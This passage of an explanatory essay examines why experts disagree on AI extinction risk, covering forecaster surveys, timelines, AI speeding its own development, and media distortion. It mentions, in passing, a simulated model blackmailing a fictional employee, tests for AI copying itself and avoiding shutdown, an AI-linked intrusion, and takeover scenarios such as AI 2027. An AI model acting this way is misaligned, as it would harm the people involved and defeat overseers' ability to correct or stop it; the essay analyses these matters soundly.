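The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more thorough remedy for unfamiliarity: an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 22 people and published the results in 2024. Those who were very worried about AI were experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, questioned each other and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement.

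At the end of the study, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially toward the other. The sceptics had heard the arguments at length from people who believed them, so lack of exposure can't explain a gap that large.

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most economically useful work by the end of the century, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. The sceptics expected change to be slower and thought that people would have time to respond. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years, and widened the outcome to include large falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. These are much closer than the two groups' estimates for extinction or collapse this century,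 which differed by a factor of more than 150.

The groups also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. The sceptics considered the end of humanity an extraordinary claim that required strong evidence. The worried participants thought that creating something more intelligent than people should be presumed dangerous, and that anyone who called it safe should have to show why.

A disagreement about the burden of proof can persist even when both sides accept the same evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 15%. Both then learn of an incident that they agree was three times as likely to happen if the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to about 0.3% and the worried person to about 35%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 15 percentage points to about 34.

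Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. This gives little reason to expect the next few years to settle the disagreement, although people can be wrong about what would persuade them.

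### Different accounts of how AI would behave

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in arguments already made in public. They used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and classified each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' and marked the premises on which the two conflicted.

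On existential risk, 40% of the underlying conflicts were about causes and 26% about forecasts. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the conflicts. Value judgements accounted for 11% of the conflicts, less than their share of the premises.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose forecasts are nearly opposite, illustrate the pattern. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree on what AI can do today. They mainly disagree about whether humanity would survive the first serious failure. LeCun expects abilities to grow gradually and countermeasures to develop with them, as spam filters did with spam. He also thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has ever kept complex software free of errors for a century, and that an existential failure would leave no chance to try again.

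Koçak and colleagues find that optimists generally see AI as something people design, which therefore has only the drives its makers give it. Pessimists see it as something that develops in training in ways its makers don't foresee. In his survey, Field found a similar division between people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

A study like this could miss value judgements because speakers often leave them unsaid. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises. This method can detect conflicts over values, since it found them in a separate debate about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. Its weaknesses are that language models made most of the judgements, that filling in unstated premises requires guesswork, and that podcast guests may not give their real reasons in public.

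Koçak and colleagues conclude that if the dispute is about causes and forecasts, evidence should in principle be able to narrow it. The adversarial collaboration suggests that this could take a long time. People can agree that a question is factual and still have no way to answer it before the technology arrives.

### Selection and incentives

A survey's choice of experts can determine its result. People who think AI could end humanity are more likely to study AI safety than people who find the idea absurd, so a survey of specialists in the risk will find a lot of concern. Surveys of people who build AI are skewed the other way, because those who find it too dangerous may never join the field or may leave it.

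*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer among attendees at a Harvard University event on AI risk was between 40% and 60% before the discussion. AI researchers had given a median answer of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The wording and format differed slightly, and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

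Interviews with insiders have the same problem. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, published videos of twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on the series, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed insiders are frightened, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

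Money can bias either side. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the same series to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. An employee with shares in such a company gains if the public believes that its product is safe, and might also gain if the public believes that the product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Researchers at safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and may find it hard to conclude that there is no danger. Hanania's article on which experts to trust carries an advertisement for Mechanize, the AI company whose founders wrote the essay calling stories of doom unfalsifiable.

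None of this shows which estimates are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection makes the published figures too high, and they may be right about forecasters and safety researchers. Among machine learning researchers as a whole, people with little interest in the subject gave the same median, which is evidence against a large selection effect. Nobody has measured any bias from worried people leaving the field.

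### Does a good record on short-term questions help?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament that had come due. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and participants' accuracy had no clear relationship to how high they put the risk of extinction. These results therefore give no clear reason to put more weight on either side's long-term forecasts.

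Both groups badly underestimated AI. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AI systems about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts gave them about 9%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The experts were less wrong, but their record on this three-year forecast gives little reason to trust their forecasts for 2100.

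Sceptics can't dismiss the missed forecasts of AI progress as irrelevant, because people who were surprised by how fast AI improved might also be surprised by what it does. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century and still thought extinction unlikely. Learning that such AI will come sooner doesn't by itself show that it will be hostile or impossible to control.

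The check also relied on only a few dozen questions whose answers were known, and most had nothing to do with AI. It could easily have missed a weak relationship between accuracy and concern.

### "Experts disagree, so nobody knows"

Hanania concludes from the quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% that the field "can't agree on anything". Hinton similarly says of the risk, in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but he adds that a 10% chance within a decade doesn't seem unreasonable.

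In one sense, it is right to infer from the experts' disagreement that they don't know the probability of catastrophe. When specialists can measure something reliably, their answers cluster, and these experts' answers don't. AI Impacts itself says that with such varied predictions, individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average. An average of many guesses can be better than any single guess, but only if the errors cancel out. Researchers who read the same papers and work in the same few places may well share their errors.

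Some estimates can be better founded than others, even when experts disagree. In the example of the doctored die, a player who has looked at four faces is better able to estimate the odds than one who has looked at two, even though they disagree and neither can see the whole die. Readers can ask which side has better reasons, and whether, for instance, LeCun's comparison with spam filters holds for a failure that nobody survives.

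People also move from "nobody knows" to "so there is nothing to worry about", which is a plain mistake. Confidence that a risk is tiny is itself a claim to knowledge. Suppose a reader thinks it 90% likely that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had it right and 10% likely that the worried group did. Her own figure should be

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%,

which is about 17 times the sceptics' figure. To stay below half a percent, she would have to be about 98% sure that the sceptics were right. A sceptic can fairly object that a frightening claim doesn't earn a 10% weight just because somebody makes it. The reader has to decide that the worried group's arguments deserve it, and those who find them worthless will give them less.

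Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Svenska Dagbladet poll of 50 Nordic researchers on the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others said that the evidence was very weak, and some said, reasonably, that too little is known to give any figure.

Hanania also overstates how little the researchers agree on. By his own quartiles, about three quarters of them put the risk at 1% or more, and about three quarters put it at 25% or less. Most therefore reject both the view that the danger is imaginary and the view that disaster is likely. Portfolio reports that 72% of researchers in the same survey wanted more research on AI safety. Taking the risk seriously evidently doesn't commit a researcher to slowing development, since 34% were most optimistic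 about the next five years if AI progressed faster and 34% if it progressed more slowly.

### What the median leaves out

A median of 10% means that half of the people who answered gave 10% or more, and half gave 10% or less. The language models and the AI researchers of December 2024 both had a median of 10%. Nearly all of the models gave answers close to 10%, while half of the researchers answered either 1% or less, or 25% or more. A reader who learns only that "the median is 10%" can't tell how widely the answers vary, and would probably imagine that most are close to 10%.

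The median also depends on who is surveyed. If a survey combined the two groups from the adversarial collaboration, adding a few more sceptics would lower the median to a fraction of a percent, and adding a few more worried people would raise it to near 20%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Averaging doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, the square root of the two odds multiplied together, because it gives as much weight to the difference between 0.1% and 1% as to the difference between 1% and 10%. That method gives about 1.7%. The two averages differ by a factor of about six, and neither is close to what either group believes.

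The differences between experts' estimates may not matter for some decisions. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, modelled a government that wants the greatest long-term well-being for its people and must weigh the wealth advanced AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. They found that even a low probability of extinction would justify spending a great deal on safety research. In some versions of the model, the government would prefer not to build such AI unless it could eliminate the risk. It can prefer to build it despite the risk if extra wealth keeps adding to well-being without limit, though even then it would pay a lot to reduce the danger.

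Their argument holds only if the spending lowers the risk. The low probabilities must also be real, but in the experiment with the lightning example, a change of wording alone lowered people's estimates by a factor of nearly a million.

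## Why experts disagree about timing

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of capability. Recent timelines for AI that can replace skilled people range from 2027 to the next century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. One of its milestones is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A median date is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

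In November the group turned to a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. On the same condition, they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

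The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many definitions. The Institute defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

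Because the 2050 median is conditional, someone whose own answers matched these medians would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Their overall estimate would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

| Who answered | Milestone | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | None clearly stated | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
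| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, as the Institute defines it | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
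| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | The same | 2116 |

### The choice of milestone

Metaculus's two dates are four years apart because the second milestone is harder to reach. For the first, a weakly general system has to hold a convincing conversation, do well on school-level tests and learn an old video game. The second adds a harder conversation test and requires the system to assemble a model car, which means controlling a robot. A forecaster who expects robots to improve slowly could give an early date for the first milestone and a late date for the second.

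The two dates from AI researchers, both from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, are harder to reconcile. The forecast was 2047 when respondents were asked about every task, and 2116 when others were asked about every occupation. Both questions concerned what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them how much would have to be automated. Whatever the reason for the gap, neither date can be treated as what AI researchers really believe.

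Some forecasters predict when a disaster will happen rather than when AI will reach a given capability. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine calls this timeline an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think the worst dangers are a few years away.

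### Which trend to extend

Many short timelines extrapolate the trend in AI models' time horizons, which METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, 125 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about seven times from 16 hours to reach a year of work.

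How long seven doublings take depends on how much of the past the forecaster uses. METR published three doubling times in January 2026:

| Period measured | Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date, counting from spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years | End of 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years | Autumn 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.75 years | Start of 2030 |

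The first row suits readers who expect the recent speed-up to last, while those who think it came from a few one-off improvements have a reason to use the third. Both rates fit the past data, so we can't tell from the data which will continue.

The calculation also assumes 16 hours is a sound starting point. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, so all seven doublings lie outside the range it could then test. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

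An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings, which would move the forecast date by three and a half to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

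Another assumption is that each doubling of the time horizon is as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some are much easier than others. For AI models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Any growth that METR recorded while models were improving within the easier range may exaggerate how fast they will improve on longer tasks.

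The 16-hour figure is also for a success rate of only 50%. At 80%, the Forecasting Research Institute puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Getting from there to a work-year would take more than nine doublings, or between 2.3 and 5 years at the same rates. The Institute's panel had expected the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours, so the model nearly reached that forecast by May. This suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that the panel's date for AGI is wrong.

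Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not give the date of an automated coder, because nobody knows what horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this in its August update and now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 in August, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

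This method has a weak starting point too. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as a rough lower bound, based on an earlier METR study. Starting from 1.04, the same growth would take until about spring 2030. The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the numbers for each method and admit they may have leaned toward their existing views.

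In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks are the wrong thing to extrapolate from. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. In this work, models succeed 80% of the time only at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted by Naam for faulty tasks and tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

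A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 15 months at the fastest of METR's rates. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly. He says it rose far less at OpenAI from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Real work is better evidence than a benchmark of how useful AI is, but his comparison covers only four months at one company. Staff may also give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

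Some researchers think no current trend leads to AGI. In Field's survey, AGI meant AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. Only 27% of the experts agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce it, and 42% agreed that it is too far away to worry about. Anyone who thinks AGI needs an undiscovered method has to guess when someone will discover it, and trends in current models are little help with that.

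### Does AI speed up its own development?

AI companies use AI to build better AI. If this speeds up progress, and the better AI speeds it up further, a forecast that assumes a steady rate will predict too late a date.

Suppose a milestone requires four more years of progress at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and the pace then holds steady, the milestone is two years away. If the pace doubles again after the first year, the milestone is 18 months away, because the first year delivers two years' worth of progress and the remaining two years' worth takes six months. If the speed-up fades because some step still needs people, the wait could be close to four years.

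The best outside evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

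Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4, which fits Naam's view that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

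Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement about data they can't see.

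Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on how well AI can take over the work researchers still do themselves. Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR's estimate of overall progress is far below 12 times the old rate. Self-reports may be too high, and experiments still need computing time no matter how quickly someone writes the code. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

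Research taste, the judgement to choose a good experiment and interpret the result, is one candidate for that last tenth. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks fully self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he based this partly on a test in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts on eight AI development tasks. The test covers running experiments and reading the results, but not deciding which problem to work on.

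AI did worse on METR's own tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an idea was good. People who expect self-improvement soon think that skill on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks, while those who expect it later doubt this, and the two tests support different sides.

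### From capability to use

Anyone forecasting when AI will transform society also has to estimate how quickly people will adopt it. After the first public power stations opened in the 1880s, electric motors took about four decades to supply half the power in American factories, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly, with its economic effects taking decades even if the technology improves fast.

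AI could have large effects before AGI arrives, because weaker systems are already spreading. On average, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI's impact on society will be comparable to electricity's or to that of something greater, such as agriculture. Their median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

Slow adoption of AI would delay some dangers more than others, depending on where they start. It would delay mass unemployment, since employers have to buy AI and reorganise their work around it. It would do little to delay an accident inside an AI company, where models can be used before release. The models behind the acceleration at Anthropic are unreleased, as was the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Sceptics may be right that hospitals and law firms will take decades to adopt AI, but that would not show that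 self-improving AI is decades away.

### How a dispute about dates becomes a dispute about probability

Suppose that two people agree that superhuman AI, once it exists, has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe soon afterwards. The first gives it a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and the second gives it 5%. Their probabilities of a catastrophe within roughly that period are

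0.6 × 20% = 12% and 0.05 × 20% = 1%.

The first person sounds twelve times as worried as the second, although both agree completely about how dangerous the technology is. Arguing about whether people could control a superhuman system would not bring them closer. They disagree about timing, so it would be more useful for them to discuss doubling times and self-improvement.

Comparing forecasts over a longer period can show whether experts disagree mainly about timing. If two forecasters agree that superhuman AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and both give it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, both will put the risk this century at about 18%, even if they expect it to arrive in different decades. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration both expected very capable AI by 2100, but their risk forecasts for the century were still far apart, so timing can't have been their main disagreement.

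People who give similar probabilities of catastrophe can also disagree about timing. Suppose a third person gives superhuman AI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, but only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her overall probability of catastrophe is therefore 1.2%, almost the same as the second person's 1%. But he might want decades of safety research, while she might see little need for it.

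For the same reason, news about how fast AI is progressing can raise someone's probability of catastrophe even if she learns nothing new about its dangers. If she raised the chance of arrival within ten years from 30% to 60% because of METR's report, and still put the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 20%, her probability of catastrophe would double from 6% to 12%.

The arrival date can also affect the danger, because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals people intend, so they want development paused or slowed. Someone who agrees might put the probability of catastrophe at 30% if such AI arrives within ten years and 10% if it arrives later. If she also sees a 60% chance of early arrival, her ten-year probability of catastrophe would be 18%.

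### The moving dates of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI could automate its own development during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. By publication, 2027 was the year the group considered most likely, but their medians were somewhat later.

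A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be earlier than her median because AGI could arrive much later than expected but only a little earlier. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, and she gives a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

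*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In January, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected news articles that had misunderstood the 2025 change, which was more gradual than it looked. In April, Kokotajlo moved his date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little, and in November the group said that the "intelligence explosion", very rapid progress driven by self-improving AI, looked likely in 2027 after all.

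These dates don't form a single series, because the April figure is for an automated coder and the November one is for a superhuman AI researcher. In August, Kokotajlo still gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also admitted that month that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The group now assumes in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates can be earlier than it actually expects.

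Forecasters should change their estimates when they learn something relevant, so a revision doesn't by itself discredit them. A forecaster whose dates never moved while AI changed this much would be harder to trust. Steady drift in one direction would be a bad sign, because a forecaster who expects to move her date later should move it now. The AI 2027 group has moved its dates both earlier and later. It also checks its scenario against events. In August it estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and it acknowledged clear misses, such as predicting a consolidation of China's AI projects that had not happened.

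But the November revision is a reason to doubt the precision of the earlier forecasts. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong but have not established why. The forecast moved this far because of one report, most of whose evidence is redacted, so it could move back just as quickly.

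In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the widely read AI blogger Zvi draws a more cautious conclusion from the same report, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace. His forecast is closer to the group's than the headlines suggest, since the group's "probably" could mean 55% and his "a little under 50%" could mean 45%.

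These revisions concern when superhuman AI might arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. The move back to 2027 has not proved the original scenario right, since its main events have not happened. Lifland and colleagues called a superhuman AI researcher likely by the end of 2027 unless companies or governments substantially slow development. If 2027 ends with neither a superhuman AI researcher nor such a slowdown, an outcome they called likely will not have happened. If development does slow substantially, there will be little evidence about how good their forecast was.

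## How news coverage merges different claims

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that humanity would die in 2027, which its writers never made. News reports about AI risk change claims in similar ways, usually by leaving something out. Five of these changes are easy to recognise:

| Change | Original claim | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The time window disappears | There is a 10% chance within ten years | There is a 10% chance |
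| A personal credence becomes an expert finding | One researcher puts the chance at 10% | Researchers have found a 10% chance |
| A test becomes an event | A model blackmailed a fictional employee in a simulation | AI is blackmailing people |
| Future systems become present ones | A superintelligence might escape human control | AI is escaping human control |
| Two speakers become one | One person gives a date and another gives a probability | One person gives both |

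Each of these changes simplifies a claim, so writers can make them without meaning to mislead anyone. Most of these changes were made to claims in two posts about AI and extinction in September 2026.

### The two posts

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the post had more than 150 million views.

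In this sentence, Coxon is reporting what other people believe. He gave no probability, and "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 50% chance. Most AI researchers might accept the weakest reading of the sentence, apart from the date, since about three quarters of those in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or more.

Evan Hubinger replied publicly within a day. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 37 million views by then. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His window runs to 2036, several years after Coxon's ends.

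Both men said the danger lay in future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction". Coxon thought the worst current models could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure.

In later interviews, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that a failure of alignment could lead to "a catastrophic outcome in the next few years". Neither phrase necessarily means extinction. A journalist who read all his interviews had to keep track of three outcomes, each with its own date.

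### What the headlines left out

CBS News ran the headline "Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'". The headline attributed the estimate to a researcher but left out its ten-year window, which the article gave in its first sentence.

The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes "in the next 10 years". But the first sentence says Hubinger "has warned there is" such a chance, which presents his estimate as a known fact. A joke below the headline puts the figure slightly below the New York Jets' chances of reaching the American football playoffs. Forecasters can base playoff odds on many past seasons and check them every year, but nobody can do this for human extinction.

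RadarOnline's headline *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026) presented Coxon's report of what AI's builders believe as his own forecast. IBTimes Australia avoided this by writing "AI Builders Fear". RadarOnline quoted Coxon's post accurately further down, so its article, like CBS News's, was better than its headline. However, it also said he objected to the pace of "AI's takeover in our daily lives". "Takeover" usually means a future seizure of power by AI, but here it means that people are using AI more.

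The reporter Amrith Ramkumar presented Hubinger's personal estimate as a shared one on television. According to a transcript from TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, he told PBS that one of Anthropic's top scientists had said, "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" of human extinction within a decade. Ramkumar kept the number and the timeframe but changed "I personally think" to "we think". Viewers couldn't tell from listening that this was a paraphrase.

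Hubinger's wording made that mistake easy. He used "we" in one sentence and "I" in the next, and he didn't explain whether "we" meant Anthropic, its safety researchers or everyone who builds advanced AI.

His "it is >10%" is also ambiguous. Read literally, "it" refers to the claim that AI *could* kill all humans, so his figure would be the probability that AI becomes able to do so. He probably meant the probability that AI actually does it, which is a much stronger claim. CBS News and Tom's Hardware repeated the ambiguity by writing of a "chance AI could kill".

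### One forecast made from two

Later that month, a humorous column in The Irish Times gave a more than 10% chance that all humans would be dead by the next World Cup, in 2030. It attributed "that specific forecast" to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic.

| | Coxon's post | Hubinger's post | The Irish Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose belief | "The people building AI" | Hubinger's own | One "whistleblower" |
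| Probability | None given | More than 10% | More than 10% |
| By when | The end of the decade | Within ten years | The 2030 World Cup |

That forecast combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline and role as whistleblower, and neither man's post contains it. The combination presents a ten-year risk as a risk over about four years, which exaggerates the danger. It also makes the worry look less common than it is, because readers learn of one alarmed insider instead of two.

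The wording of the posts contributed to the confusion. "By the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" sound almost the same, and Hubinger began by saying that Coxon was correct, so a reader could reasonably think he was giving a probability for Coxon's deadline. The mistake would have been much less likely if Hubinger had written "by 2036".

Most of the column is an interview with Carissa Véliz, who doubts all such forecasts, and it ends by cheerfully telling readers that humanity has an almost 90% chance of surviving to 2030, so it wasn't trying to frighten anyone. Writers who think a number is meaningless may see little reason to check what it refers to.

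The same column merged two groups of forecasters from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. It reported that 89 superforecasters "and other experts" put the chance of extinction by AI by the end of the century at 0.38%. That was the superforecasters' median, while the AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times as high. The column left out this disagreement.

### A survey answer on television

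In November 2026 the AI Impacts survey came up on a programme from TVW, a broadcaster in Washington State. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, said that the median AI researcher sees "something like" a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep building it.

The survey combined extinction with permanent, severe disempowerment in one question, so it gives no median for extinction alone. A researcher who answered 10% might have meant a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 9% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

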